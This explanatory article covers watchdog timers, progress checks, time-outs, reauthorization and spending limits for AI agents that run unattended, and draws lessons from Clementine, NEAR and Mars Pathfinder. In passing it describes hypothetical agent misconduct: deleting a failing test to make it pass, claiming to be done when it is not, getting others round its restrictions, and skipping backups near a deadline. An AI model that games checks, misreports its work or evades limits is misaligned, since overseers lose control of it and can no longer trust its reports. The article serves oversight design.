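# Watchdog timers, automatic pauses and hard limits for AI agents that run unattended

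## How an AI agent runs unattended, and the timers and limits that can stop it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model uses tools to carry out a task. The model calls a tool, such as a web search or a command line, uses the result to choose its next step, and repeats this until it produces a final answer. Some agents run for hours without anyone watching or approving their steps. They can get stuck, drift from the task, run up a bill or damage something before anyone notices, so developers give them automatic stops. The oldest is the watchdog timer, which engineers have long used to restart computers that hang. Others are limits on how much an agent may do or spend.

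### The agent loop

A programmer might go home in the evening and leave a coding agent to fix a failing test in the login module. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes almost the same job in its documentation. The harness (the software around the model) sends Claude the request along with a description of the available tools. Claude first outputs a call to run the tests, and the harness runs them and returns three failures. Claude's second output is a call to read two files, the code and its tests. Its third is a call to make an edit and rerun the tests, which all pass. Claude then writes a short closing message with no tool call, and the loop ends.

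Each pass is a turn, which consists of a model call, any tool calls it produces, and the return of their results to the model. Anthropic counts four turns in this job, three with tool calls plus the closing message. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, which describes OpenAI's coding agent, Bolin (2026) instead uses "turn" for everything from the user's message to the final reply. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in one such turn, so a cap on these turns would limit very little.

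The documented job is short because the edit works. Suppose instead that the login test depends on a server that is down, so no change to the code can make it pass. The model makes another edit on the fourth turn and another on the fifth. The harness keeps running the tools and calling the model again, and stops only when the model's output contains no tool call. According to Anthropic's documentation, without limits the loop runs until Claude finishes on its own, which is fine for a well-scoped task but can take a long time on a request like "improve this codebase".

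*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the code of a real project called bisheng, in which a function calls a model in a loop that repeats as long as the model's reply contains a tool call. When that call is for a web search, the function adds the reply and a tool message to the conversation and sends the longer conversation back to the model. The function has no iteration counter or timer. The loop may well exit, but the exit depends on model output and "is not a deterministic bound". Hou and colleagues don't treat looping as a fault in itself, since agents have to iterate to get anything done. They look for an effective bound, which is a limit that covers the whole path that can repeat and doesn't depend on the model's output. The bisheng function has a break statement, but it isn't an effective bound because it exits only an inner loop over the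 tool calls, and the outer loop continues.

An agent can also lose early instructions during a long run. The conversation grows with every turn, and when it nears the maximum the model can take in, the harness replaces the older part with a summary. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost when this happens. If the programmer typed "don't touch the tests" at seven, that line could be gone by two in the morning, unless it is in a file that the harness sends with every request.

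Some developers deliberately keep an agent running after the model tries to stop. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes an experiment in which a coding agent was meant to run for tens of hours. The model frequently signalled that it was done, so the experimenters had software reply each time with a message telling it to continue. After a few hours the agent became less active and often fell into idling loops. The experimenters found that restarting its session every hour helped.

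### The watchdog timer

*The Grenade Timer* (Stajano and Anderson, 2000) describes the basic watchdog as a counter that counts down with each clock tick and resets the processor when it reaches zero. Working software keeps reloading the counter before then, so the reset happens when the software locks up and stops reloading it. Engineers developed the device for industrial process control, where electrical surges could flip bits in memory and leave a processor executing nonsense with nobody nearby to restart it.

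The mechanism has four steps:

1. Something starts a countdown.
2. A regular signal from the watched system, the heartbeat, sets it back to its starting value.
3. If the signal fails to come, the countdown expires.
4. Expiry triggers a corrective action.

In an embedded computer, the action is usually a reboot, or a switch to a safe state with motors and heaters off. For the overnight coding agent, it could be killing a hung command, suspending the session, or sending a message to the programmer's phone.

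A watchdog timer can't do its job if it fails along with the system it watches. In *Great Watchdog Timers For Embedded Systems*, Ganssle therefore recommends a watchdog that is independent of the main system, runs on its own clock, and has settings that the watched software cannot change. He describes an industrial gauge that measured hot steel by sending gamma rays through it. When its code crashed, the watchdog correctly closed the lead shutter over the radiation source. But the crashed code was still executing, and it made the watchdog reopen the shutter while a company vice-president had his head in the beam.

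The same requirement turns up with AI agents. Sadler, Graham and Worley (2026), in *Big Brains, Tiny Board*, built a small camera rig that photographs fruit-fly vials every ten minutes, with a coding agent on board to maintain the software. During development someone stopped a video service while working on an unrelated dashboard. That cut off the image capture, nothing restarted it, and the experiment lost 51 hours of pictures before anyone noticed. The redesigned rig sends regular check-ins to a separate service, which messages the researcher when they stop. "An agent cannot report its own death," as they put it. The agent also runs a daily health check, but in a later 26-day run it was logged out for eleven days, and a check that relies on the agent is no use on those days. (The pictures kept coming, because by then a plain script was taking them.)

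### Four kinds of automatic stop

A classic watchdog fires when a program stops resetting it, but a program that has gone wrong often stays active. Ganssle points out in *Watchdogs Redux* that a crashed program rarely stops; it generally runs on from some random address, executing incorrect instructions. The only task still running may be the one that resets the watchdog. An agent that has gone wrong is, if anything, busier. The coding agent that keeps editing the login module because a server is down produces new text and tool calls all night, so a timer that restarts at every sign of activity will never fire.

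Ganssle's remedy for embedded code is to make the heartbeat harder to produce, so the program should reset the timer only after it has done several unrelated things correctly. In his example, the main loop starts by setting a variable to a fixed value. One routine adds a number and checks the sum, a later routine adds another and checks again, and the timer restarts only if the final total matches the expected value. The equivalent progress check for the coding agent would be a countdown that restarts when the number of failing tests falls, but not when the agent merely produces output. Simpler progress checks look for repeats of the same tool call.

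Another approach caps a run's total time or usage, regardless of progress. Stajano and Anderson proposed a hardware version for cheap chips on which a guest program has the same powers as the operating system. An ordinary watchdog can't contain a hostile guest there, because the guest can also reload the counter. Their grenade timer can't be reloaded once it is running. The guest may hand back control early, but nothing, not even the operating system, can postpone the end. A hard limit on an agent should be just as impossible to postpone, but it may not be if it is stored in a settings file that the agent can edit from its command line. For example, *Bounded Autonomy* (2026), which proposes a defence against attacks that make agents waste resources, sets limits of 100 model calls, 400 tool calls and 100 steps per run, 120 seconds for any single tool call, and 2,100 seconds (35 minutes) for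 the whole process.

A presence timer fires when no person has interacted with the agent or reviewed its work for a set time, regardless of how well the work is going.

| Automatic stop | What it measures | What it would catch overnight |
|---|---|---|
| Silence timer | Time since the agent's last output or activity | A test command waits for a password that nobody will type, and nothing more happens |
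| Progress check | Whether the agent is getting nearer to its goal | The agent makes an edit, gets the same failure, undoes the edit and makes it again |
| Presence timer | Time since a person last interacted with or reviewed the agent | The agent deletes the failing test, then starts rewriting other modules, with new output and passing tests all the while |
| Hard limit | Total turns, tokens (the word fragments that models process), money, calls or running time | The agent tries one new and expensive idea after another until morning |

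The stops overlap, and each can fail in an obvious way. A silence timer can kill a healthy run whose test suite takes forty minutes. A check for repeated calls misses the agent that deletes the test and moves on, because every step is new. A presence timer fires whether the run is going well or badly. Hard limits cap spending but don't control what the agent does within the cap, and deleting a database takes only one tool call. They can also cut off good work. In Anthropic's four-turn job, a cap of two turns would have stopped the run before the edit that fixed the problem. There is separate theory on where to set the threshold.

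### Pause, termination and reauthorization

A pause keeps the agent's state so that the work can continue, while a termination ends the run for good. Whether a stop is a pause or a termination depends on the harness as much as on the trigger. For example, when an agent built with Anthropic's kit reaches its turn or spending limit, the run ends with an error, but the result includes a session number. The programmer can use that number to resume the session with its earlier context, including the files the agent had read and the actions it had taken, so a hard limit can work as a pause.

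The harness should also record why the run stopped, because the programmer could otherwise mistake a run that hit a limit for one that finished. Strands Agents, another toolkit for building agents, reports a different reason depending on whether the run was cancelled from outside, reached its turn limit or reached its token limit.

A pause can also require reauthorization, which means the agent stays stopped until a person has reviewed its work and renewed its permission. The hourly resets in *Is this machine playing?* did not require it. The agent received a warning five minutes before each reset, saved its notes to files, and started again from them without anyone reviewing its work. These resets dealt with idling, but they would not have corrected an agent that was working hard at the wrong task.

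### The time-out proposal of 2023

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, published by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI in December 2023, contains an early statement of this idea for language-model agents. To reduce the risk of accidents from agents that run unsupervised for longer than intended, it suggested that whoever deploys an agent could make it periodically "time out" until a human reviews and reauthorizes it. The proposal is one sentence long, with no specified interval and no experiment to test it.

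Shavit and colleagues list it under one of seven practices, which include testing an agent before use, requiring approval for risky actions, monitoring the agent automatically, and making sure that a user can always shut it down. They describe the practices as defence in depth, or layers that back each other up, and say that even all seven together are not enough for the systems of the day. They also suggest a circuit breaker, which would shut an agent down automatically when some indicator of risk crosses a threshold, much as stock markets halt trading after a steep fall. The paper distinguishes between ending an agent's run and halting one category of action, for instance by revoking its access to financial credentials. An agent that stops halfway through a job may also need a fallback procedure, such as a script that tells people what it left undone.

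Two of their warnings apply directly to the time-out. Hard-coded restrictions may become less effective as agents become more capable, because an agent could get someone else to do what it isn't allowed to do itself. And a person who has to approve many decisions makes each one quickly and with less thought. The second warning was about approving individual actions, but the problem seems at least as likely to affect someone who has six hours of logs to review in the morning.

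They also said that the benefits of such measures have to be weighed against the loss of capability and usefulness. With a two-hour time-out, for example, the overnight agent pauses at nine in the evening and stays paused until the programmer gets in, even if one more turn would have fixed the test. By contrast, the agent in *GenericAgent* (2026) begins an unsupervised session when its user has been away for more than 30 minutes, and picks its own tasks. A policy limits what it may do during the session. It can inspect, report, build tools and carry out reversible maintenance on the local machine, but it may not publish anything, make payments or modify the system destructively.

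## What theory says about choosing a timeout or a budget

Shavit and colleagues proposed a timeout without saying how long it should be. No single timeout suits every agent, and two old results from computer science explain why any timer will sometimes be wrong. But a developer who can estimate how often runs hang, and how bad a mistake would be, can work out a reasonable timeout with a few lines of algebra. A similar calculation gives the most an agent can spend beyond its budget.

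### A finite timeout is a bet

Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no general procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will ever finish. The usual proof starts by assuming that such a procedure exists. A programmer could then write a program that runs the procedure on its own code, loops forever if the answer is "finishes", and finishes if the answer is "loops forever". The procedure is wrong about this program either way, so no such procedure can exist.

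It can still be easy to tell whether a particular program will stop. A loop limited to 100 passes will end, which is why a turn limit is useful. A developer who adds one to the bisheng search loop no longer needs to know whether the model would ever stop generating search calls. The limit guarantees an end, but the developer can't tell from it whether the run it cut off was one turn from success. Waiting longer would settle the question only if the run finished, because a run that is still going may or may not finish later.

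Calude and Stay, in *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt*, calculate the odds that a program still running will eventually finish. Their example is a toy machine with only eight possible programs. Two finish at the first step, four finish between steps 8 and 16, and two never finish. At step 5, six programs are still running and four of them will finish, so giving up on a program then would be wrong two times out of three. After step 15, only one of the three remaining programs will finish.

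Nobody has a full table of running times for real programs. For programs of a given length, there is a time after which any that are still running will never finish, but no algorithm can compute that time for every length. Calude and Stay assume a probability distribution for running times. For any chosen error rate, they can then compute a time after which the chance that a running program will ever finish is below that rate. That time depends on the assumed distribution, just as any timeout for an agent depends on assumptions about how long its runs take.

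### A slow process and a dead one

An agent also depends on machines that its developer can't see into. The harness may run on the programmer's computer while the model runs on a server elsewhere. If no reply comes, the server may have crashed, or the reply may still be on its way.

Chandra and Toueg (1996), in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, study networks with no upper limit on how long a message or a computing step can take. There, no wait is long enough to distinguish a crashed process from one that is "very slow". Agents constantly present a milder version of this problem. Hong (2026), in *AgentLens*, ran ten agent frameworks on 11 matched coding tasks and found that they spent about 47% to 78% of their running time waiting for the model's replies. The local processor was almost idle during those waits, so a silence timer based only on processor activity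 could easily kill a healthy agent.

Chandra and Toueg describe a failure detector, which is any mechanism that lists the processes it suspects of having crashed, by two properties:

- **Completeness** means that the detector eventually suspects every process that has crashed, and goes on suspecting it. In the strong form every working process comes to suspect the crashed one, and in the weak form at least one does.
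- **Accuracy** limits false suspicions. The strictest form allows none at all. A weaker form requires only that at least one working process never comes under suspicion. Each of these also has an "eventual" version, which allows mistakes for a while and has to hold only from some point on.

Two forms of completeness and four of accuracy give eight classes of detector. Either property is easy to achieve alone. A detector can be complete by suspecting everything, as a watchdog with a one-second timeout nearly does, or accurate by suspecting nothing, like a watchdog that is switched off.

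Their paper outlines a practical detector built from timeouts. Each process regularly sends the others a heartbeat. If a heartbeat is late, the other processes add the sender to their lists of suspects. If it then arrives, they remove the sender and allow it more time in future. If delays have no upper limit, this scheme could keep making mistakes forever, but in many real systems the timeout eventually grows long enough that the mistakes stop.

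An agent's watchdog can't easily learn in this way if it kills the agent when the timer expires, because the late heartbeat then never arrives. Chandra and Toueg want a false suspicion to do no harm, so in their design a suspected process keeps working. They contrast this with Isis, an earlier system that forced any suspected process to crash, which soon made even false suspicions true. A watchdog that kills agents works like Isis, so every alarm in its log is followed by a dead agent, even if the alarm was false. A pause at least lets someone inspect the agent and find out whether the alarm was justified.

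### Deriving a timeout

If mistakes are unavoidable, the aim is to make them cheap. Suppose that a share *p* of runs hang and never recover, and that each minute of a hung run costs *c*. The other runs are good, and stopping one of them by mistake costs *L*. If the timer stops every run that is still going after *T* minutes, the expected cost per run is

p·c·T + (1 − p)·L·P(good run lasts longer than T)

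The left-hand term rises with *T*, because hung runs go on costing money until the timer fires. The right-hand term falls, because fewer good runs are still going. Let *f* be the density of finishing times for good runs, so that *f(T)* is roughly the share of them that finish in the minute after *T*. Adding a minute to the timeout costs p·c and saves (1 − p)·L·f(T). At the best setting these are equal, which gives

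f(T) = p·c / ((1 − p)·L)

This holds if the best *T* is positive and finite. If the equation has more than one solution, the minimum is at one where *f* is falling, and the developer should still compare it with a timeout of zero.

As an invented example, suppose the finishing times of good runs follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 20 minutes. The chance that a good run lasts longer than *T* minutes is then e^(−T/20), and the density at *T* is that chance divided by 20. Suppose also that 5% of runs hang, a hung run costs $0.50 a minute, and a false stop costs $40. The right-hand side of the equation is 0.025/38, or about 0.00066, and solving for *T* gives about 87 minutes. This timeout falsely stops 1.3% of good runs.

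| Timeout | Good runs stopped | Cost of hung runs, per run started | Cost of false stops, per run started | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 22% | $0.75 | $8.48 | $9.23 |
| 60 minutes | 5% | $1.50 | $1.89 | $3.39 |
| 87 minutes | 1.3% | $2.17 | $0.50 | $2.67 |
| 120 minutes | 0.2% | $3.00 | $0.09 | $3.09 |
| 240 minutes | almost none | $6.00 | almost nothing | $6.00 |

With these numbers, setting the timeout an hour too short is much worse than setting it an hour too long. Of the runs still going at 87 minutes, four out of five are hung, and the rest are good runs that need more time.

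The best timeout is shorter when a false stop costs less. Suppose the harness pauses the run and the programmer can easily resume it, so that a false stop costs $4 instead of $40. The best timeout then drops to about 41 minutes, and the timer interrupts 13% of good runs. The lower cost is realistic only if someone is available to resume the run.

The answer also changes if a bad run does expensive damage. If each minute of a bad run costs $50, perhaps because the agent is sending wrong refunds to customers, one more minute of timeout always costs more than it saves, and the best *T* is zero. In this example, the same is true at any cost above $38 a minute. Such an agent isn't worth running unattended with any timeout, so the developer should have someone watch it, remove its access to refunds, or not run it.

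The same equation can set a silence timer if *T* is the length of a silence, *c* is the cost of each minute after the agent falls silent, and *f* describes the longest silence in a good run. A test suite that takes forty minutes without printing anything counts as a forty-minute silence, even if the whole run lasts three hours.

### What the simple model leaves out

The model leaves out the running cost of good runs. If they also cost $0.50 a minute, stopping a slow one saves money, and the best timeout falls from 87 minutes to about 81. Other simplifications can matter more. The cost of an interruption is fixed at $40, whether it interrupts five minutes of work or eighty. The model also assumes that a bad run does damage at a steady rate, and no choice of *T* adequately protects against a single destructive call in the second minute.

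A larger difficulty is that *p* and *f* are unknown. An error in *p* is tolerable in the exponential example, where the best timeout is about 120 minutes if 1% of runs hang and about 72 minutes if 10% do. The finishing times are harder to estimate, because logs mix runs that went well with runs that were slowed by errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty, so a run's length often depends on errors as well as the size of the job. A developer who fits *f* to every finished run will include many that were slowed by errors, and will set the timeout long enough to allow for them.

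An existing timeout distorts the logs too. If the harness stops every run at one hour, the developer can't tell from the logs how many good runs would have finished in 70 minutes. They would have to let some runs go past the limit, perhaps with a person watching, to find out.

### Long tails

If running times follow an exponential distribution, a run that has lasted an hour has the same expected time left as one that has just started. Agents' running times probably don't behave like this. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) measured ten agent applications and found them "long-running and heavy-tailed", meaning that very long runs are much more common than under an exponential distribution. Coding tasks in one application often took more than ten minutes, and research tasks in another could take several hours.

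The lengths of good runs might instead follow a heavy-tailed distribution with the same 20-minute mean, in which the chance that a run lasts longer than *T* minutes is 1/(1 + T/20)². With the original costs, the best timeout would again be about 87 minutes, by coincidence, but the timer would stop 3.5% of good runs instead of 1.3%, and two in five of the runs it stopped would be good. A good run that had already lasted 87 minutes would need another 107 minutes on average.

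Reducing false stops also requires a much longer timeout when run times are heavy-tailed. To falsely stop only one good run in a thousand, the developer needs a timeout of 138 minutes in the exponential case and more than ten hours in the heavy-tailed one. Errors in *p* also matter more in the heavy-tailed case, where the best timeout rises from about 63 minutes to 165 as the share of hung runs falls from 10% to 1%.

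However, a long tail in the logs may come from failing runs. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) counted turns per task for several combinations of models and task sets, and found long tails that depended on the model. One tail came from a Gemma model (from Google's open family) that got stuck in a failure loop on tasks that needed many edits, when it ran without extended reasoning. A Qwen model averaged 62.4 turns on the programming tasks of SWE-bench Pro, and its runs were consistently long. A tight turn limit would have saved money on the Gemma runs, but a limit of 50 would probably have cut off a typical Qwen run. A developer therefore needs to read some of the long runs before fitting a curve to them, and may need a separate timeout for each model and type of task.

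### How many missed heartbeats to allow

With heartbeats, the developer chooses how often the process sends one and how many in a row must go missing before the alarm fires. Suppose the process sends one every 10 seconds and the network loses 1% of them, independently and at random. The chance that any particular three in a row go missing is 0.01³, or one in a million. The process sends 259,200 heartbeats in 30 days, so an alarm that fires after three misses gives about 0.26 false alarms in that time, or roughly one every four months. If the process dies just after sending a heartbeat, the alarm fires about 30 seconds later.

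| Misses before the alarm | Longest delay in noticing a death | False alarms in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 10 seconds | 2,592 |
| 2 | About 20 seconds | 26 |
| 3 | About 30 seconds | 0.26 |
| 4 | About 40 seconds | 0.0026 |

Allowing one more missed heartbeat adds ten seconds of delay and makes false alarms a hundred times rarer. Sending heartbeats more often allows more misses within the same delay but increases traffic.

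*On the Quality of Service of Failure Detectors* (Chen, Toueg and Aguilera, 2000) gives a general method for choosing a timeout. In its worked example, the network loses 1% of messages and delays the rest by 0.02 seconds on average. The user wants to detect a crash within 30 seconds, have no more than one false alarm a month on average, and clear false alarms within a minute on average. The method gives one heartbeat every 9.97 seconds, close to the 10 seconds from the simple calculation. The 0.03-second difference gives the last of the three heartbeats time to cross the network before the deadline.

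Chen and colleagues also improve on the usual timer, which starts a fixed countdown whenever a heartbeat arrives. With that timer, a heartbeat that arrives very quickly starts the next countdown early, so it may expire too soon. If the last heartbeat before a crash is very slow, the countdown starts late and the alarm is delayed. They instead base the deadlines on when the process should send its heartbeats, so a fast or slow message doesn't shift them. The basic version needs synchronized clocks on both machines.

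The choice of accuracy measure also matters. Two detectors can both be right 75% of the time while one makes mistakes four times as often and corrects them faster. The share of time a detector is right may be the important number for a status page, but for a watchdog that terminates agents it is the number of mistakes, because each one may destroy a run.

The weak point in this arithmetic is its assumption that heartbeats are lost independently. A 40-second network outage removes three or four in a row, so one outage a week would cause about four false alarms a month, regardless of the 0.26 in the table. Chen and colleagues note that networks behave differently at busy and quiet times, so they suggest re-estimating losses and delays from recent heartbeats and adjusting the settings. That helps with slow changes, but not with a sudden outage. For the overnight agent, it may be simplest to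 allow several minutes of silence, since few jobs need someone to notice a crash within 30 seconds.

### How far an agent can overshoot its budget

A harness that adds up the bills and stops at a spending limit can still exceed it, because the cost of a model call is usually unknown until the call finishes. Suppose the harness starts a new call whenever the total cost of finished calls is below a budget *B*. Up to *k* calls can run in parallel, and none costs more than *m* dollars.

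Consider the last call that the harness starts. At that moment completed spending is below *B*. Including the new call, at most *k* calls are in progress, and together they can cost at most k·m. The harness starts nothing more, so total spending stays below

B + k·m

With a $10 budget and a maximum of $0.75 per call, eight parallel calls could bring the total close to $16, while running one call at a time keeps it below $10.75. The overshoot depends on how many calls run at once and how much each costs, not on the budget, so it is proportionally largest for small budgets.

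The harness can prevent the overshoot by reserving money before each call. It first checks that completed spending, plus all current reservations, plus *m* for the new call, is at most *B*. When the call ends, the harness replaces the reservation with the actual cost. This keeps spending from exceeding *B*. The check and the reservation have to be a single step, or two parallel workers could both pass the check and reserve the same remaining money.

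Reservations can also delay calls and leave money unspent. In the example, the harness can't start an eighth parallel call once completed spending passes $4, even if the calls turn out to cost only ten cents each. It has to wait for other calls to finish and release the money they reserved but didn't spend. The run may also end with up to $0.75 left over that no call was allowed to use.

Both results need a true maximum for *m*. For a model call, the harness can calculate one from the input length and a cap on the output length. A tool that rents a cloud server has a maximum only if the server has a time limit. If the provider reports costs several minutes late, every call since the last report counts as in progress, so *k* may be far larger than the number of calls running at once. Time limits overshoot for the same reason. If the harness checks the clock only between turns, a run can exceed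 its limit by the length of the longest turn.

### When restarting beats waiting

After a timeout, the harness can restart the run from the beginning, which sometimes gets the job done sooner than waiting. For example, a task might take ten minutes half of the time and ten hours the other half, depending on whether the agent happens to start with a good idea. Letting the first run finish takes 305 minutes on average. If the harness restarts the agent every ten minutes, each attempt has an even chance of success, and the job takes 20 minutes on average.

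If attempts are independent and the harness restarts each one after *t* minutes, the expected total time is the average length of an attempt, capped at *t*, divided by the chance that an attempt finishes within *t*. With exponential finishing times, this is the same for every *t*, so restarting makes no difference. With the heavy-tailed distribution above, restarting every 20 minutes reduces the average total time from 20 minutes to about 13. But if every run takes exactly an hour, restarting after 50 minutes means the job never finishes. Restarting is worthwhile when a run that has already gone on for a long time has longer left, on average, than a new one.

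Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman (1993) studied how to set time limits when the distribution of run times is unknown. Their method uses limits of 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4 and so on. After every two attempts at one limit, it makes an attempt at twice that limit. Most attempts are short, but the limit eventually becomes long enough for a run of any length. *Faster Motion Planning via Restarts* (2025), which applies restarts to finding paths for robots, states their guarantee. If the best possible strategy takes an expected time *O*, theirs takes at most a constant factor times O·log O, and in the worst case no method that lacks the distribution can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

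The theorem is about algorithms that run for a random time but always give a correct answer. An agent can claim to have finished when it hasn't, so the harness needs its own check, such as whether the login tests pass. The attempts also have to be independent, and they aren't if the login server is down, because every restart will fail for the same reason. Finally, the agent's actions must be safe to repeat. A robot's path planner can throw away a hundred unfinished plans because it hasn't moved anything yet, but restarting an agent that has already emailed a customer could send the email again.

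### Time limits and learning agents

So far the limit has had no effect on what the agent does before it fires. That may not be true of an agent that learns under time limits. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and receives rewards, and many methods also learn a value for each situation, which is an estimate of the total future reward from there. After each step, the method moves its estimate towards a target. If the attempt has ended, the target is just the latest reward, *r*. Otherwise it is

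r + γ·v(s′)

where v(s′) is the estimated value of the next situation and γ, a number up to 1, reduces the weight of later rewards.

Developers commonly stop training attempts after a fixed number of steps. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, show that mistaking these stops for real endings distorts the estimates of future reward. Suppose a simulated robot is hopping along well when time runs out. If the method treats this as a real ending, like a fall, it records that no more reward was to come. On another attempt the robot is in the same position with plenty of time left, and the method records a high value. The estimate for that position becomes an inaccurate average of the two.

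The remedy depends on whether the time limit is part of the task. If the real task has no limit and the developer uses short attempts only for training, the method should keep the v(s′) term, the estimated value of the next state, when an attempt reaches its time limit. With this change, a simulated robot trained on attempts of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps.

If the task really ends at the time limit, the agent's input should include the time remaining. In an example from Pardo and colleagues, an agent starts in situation A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to situation B for a reward of 1. It can't leave B, and loses 1 on every further step. The best plan is to stay in A and jump on the last step, but an agent that doesn't know how much time is left can do no better than never jumping.

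That last-step jump is worthwhile only because the penalty would come after the end. Agents that knew the remaining time also learned other behavior like this. One hopping robot threw itself forward just before the end to gain distance, and would have fallen if the simulation had continued. In another task, a car could wait in a slow queue or overtake, with a 10% risk of a crash on each attempt. If the car was one place from the exit with one step left, overtaking gave it an 80% chance of reaching the exit, against 50% for waiting. With plenty of time left, waiting was almost certain to work. Pardo and colleagues' agent learned to decide whether to overtake based on the time and distance remaining.

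An unattended agent with a visible countdown could have a similar incentive if its training rewarded only what it achieved before the limit. With three minutes left, it might skip a slow backup because any resulting trouble would come after the run ended. Hiding the countdown removes that incentive, but it also prevents the agent from planning to save its work before the limit. These predictions come from simple simulated tasks, and language models also learn in other ways. *AgentTime* (2026) is one attempt to measure how well language-model agents control their own running time.

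Some current training methods for language models cut off the longest attempts. *DARTS* (2026) describes a system that generates several attempts at each problem. On problems with extremely long attempts, it halts the rest as soon as it has enough valid ones. This saves computing time and avoids the mistake Pardo and colleagues described, counting an interrupted attempt as a completed one. But on those problems the model learns only from the attempts that finished soonest. *DARTS* justifies this on the grounds that even the shorter attempts at such difficult problems tend to be long.

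## What watchdogs and automatic halts have done in spacecraft, trains and markets

Spacecraft, trains and stock exchanges have used automatic stops for decades, and investigators have described in detail how some of them worked or failed. These systems are usually easier to protect than an AI agent. A spacecraft can close its thruster valves and a train can apply its brakes, while an agent halfway through changing a database may have no safe state to return to. Many controllers also repeat the same work at regular intervals, so a missed cycle is good evidence of a fault.

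### Clementine

Clementine was a small American spacecraft that mapped the Moon for about two months in 1994 and then set off for the asteroid Geographos. On 7 May, at 14:39 Universal Time according to NASA, a computer fault caused a thruster to fire and use up the propellant. According to Ganssle, the computer hit an arithmetic error of a kind it had already handled some 3,000 times, then the data it sent to Earth became erratic and froze. Controllers spent 20 minutes sending software resets, which had no effect. A hardware reset closed the valves, but by then the tanks were nearly empty and the spacecraft was spinning at 80 revolutions per minute.

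The designers had foreseen runaway thrusters and written software timers to cut off any firing after 100 milliseconds. *The NEAR Rendezvous Burn Anomaly of December 1998* (Hoffman, Ebert and colleagues, 1999) reports that this software had an undetected bug and that the thrusters stayed open for 11 minutes. Ganssle and the Aerospace Corporation's *lessons from mistakes* instead attribute the failure to the frozen computer, which could no longer run the timers. In either case, nothing outside the software was in place to close the valves.

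The processor had a built-in hardware watchdog, but the project left it unused over the lead software designer's objections. If the watchdog had reset the computer after one second, the thrusters would have used less than 1% of the fuel they burned in 11 minutes. The software team later wished they had used it, but doubted that a simple watchdog would have caught this failure.

According to the National Academies' *Mission Implementation*, Clementine was also launched before its team had written and tested all the software, its computers crashed often, and the operations team was exhausted by the end of the lunar mapping. Ganssle counts about 16 earlier occasions when controllers had to send a hardware reset, doing by hand what a watchdog does automatically, but on 7 May they did so too late.

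An agent's harness can have the same weakness. If it checks the clock only after each tool call returns, a call that never returns disables the time limit. A separate process that can kill the harness would still enforce the limit. But killing an agent may be less safe than closing a thruster valve, which is nearly always safe, because the agent could be between two steps of a payment.

### NEAR

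The engineers of the next asteroid mission, the Near Earth Asteroid Rendezvous (NEAR), put the thruster timer in hardware. An electronic circuit held each thruster open for only 20 or 40 milliseconds, so the software had to send further commands to keep it firing. Hoffman and colleagues, who investigated NEAR's accident, say the designers chose this specifically to prevent a repeat of Clementine's accident. On 20 December 1998, NEAR still fired its thrusters thousands of times and lost 29 kg of fuel during 27 hours out of contact.

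The accident began with a false stop and went through several stages:

1. The main engine started a planned 15-minute burn, with a sideways jolt that probably exceeded 0.15 m/s². A safety limit of 0.10 m/s² aborted the burn within a fraction of a second. The jolt was normal, and a similar one had occurred the only other time the engine had fired in flight.
2. The abort triggered a prewritten script. It lacked the commands to switch steering from the thrusters back to the reaction wheels, which turn a spacecraft without using fuel.
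3. The spacecraft swung past the Sun, and its software began firing thrusters to shed the excess rotation. If one of these firings lasted more than 300 seconds, a rule switched control to a backup unit.
4. After five switches, the rule stopped applying, as its designers had intended. Later firings had no such limit, and the longest went on for over 1,000 seconds. The investigators think most of the fuel was probably lost in this period.

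The Aerospace Corporation presents NEAR as a success for hard-wired watchdogs, saying that the computer crashed but the timer cut off every firing. Hoffman and colleagues found no evidence of a hardware failure in any processor. On their account, the software was still running and kept requesting more thrust. A 40-millisecond limit on each command can't prevent repeated firings, because it doesn't limit the number of commands. Hoffman's team never fully explained why the firings went on for so long, even after 128 simulations, partly because a low-voltage shutdown had erased the detailed recordings.

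A two-minute limit on each tool call leaves the same gap if the agent can make any number of calls, so the whole run needs a limit too. The five-switch rule is also a warning for anyone who sets a harness to restart a failing agent a fixed number of times. The agent should stay stopped after the last restart fails.

NEAR's timeouts also interfered with each other. An internal timer was meant to end each firing at 270 seconds, before the 300-second rule took effect. But each firing began after a delay, which made 270 seconds slightly too long. Several other timeouts were also set to 300 seconds, and the investigators warned that this could cause dangerous races between them. A harness could have similar trouble if it sets the same ten-minute limit for a tool and for the run that uses it.

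The easiest lesson to apply is to test the stop itself. NEAR's team had simulated the planned burn on a replica of the spacecraft's computers, but not an aborted burn. When they simulated aborts after the accident, every run showed the effect of the faulty script. An agent's developer can easily run such a test by setting a limit of three turns and checking what state the harness leaves behind.

### Mars Pathfinder

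According to Jones's *Mars Rover Experience with Threads* (1997), Mars Pathfinder's computer began resetting itself a few days after the spacecraft landed on 4 July 1997. Reeves, who led the Pathfinder software team, explained the cause in *What really happened on Mars?* (1997).

The computer exchanged data with its instruments eight times a second. One task scheduled each exchange, and another distributed the results. Before setting up the next exchange, the scheduling task checked whether the distribution task had finished. If it hadn't, the software reset the computer, so the check was a watchdog with a deadline of about an eighth of a second.

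The distribution task was missing the deadline because of a fault called priority inversion. The distribution task had high priority, but it sometimes needed a lock (a marker that lets only one task use a resource at a time) held by the low-priority weather task. The weather task needed only a moment to release the lock, but medium-priority tasks kept interrupting it, so the distribution task had to wait for all of them.

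Each reset restarted the hardware and software and cancelled the rest of that day's commands. The spacecraft kept the data it had already collected and did the remaining work the next day. But the resets didn't fix the fault, which could recur whenever the weather task was collecting data and the computer was busy. The team ran the same activities repeatedly in the laboratory and reproduced the failure in under 18 hours. They then changed a setting so that a task holding the lock temporarily inherits the priority of the task waiting for it, and sent the change to Mars.

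Restarting an agent can similarly leave the cause in place, for example when the login server is down. The cause may also be harder to find than Pathfinder's was, because a model can respond differently when a developer repeats the same task. A deadline as strict as Pathfinder's would not suit an agent whose turns take anywhere from two seconds to forty minutes.

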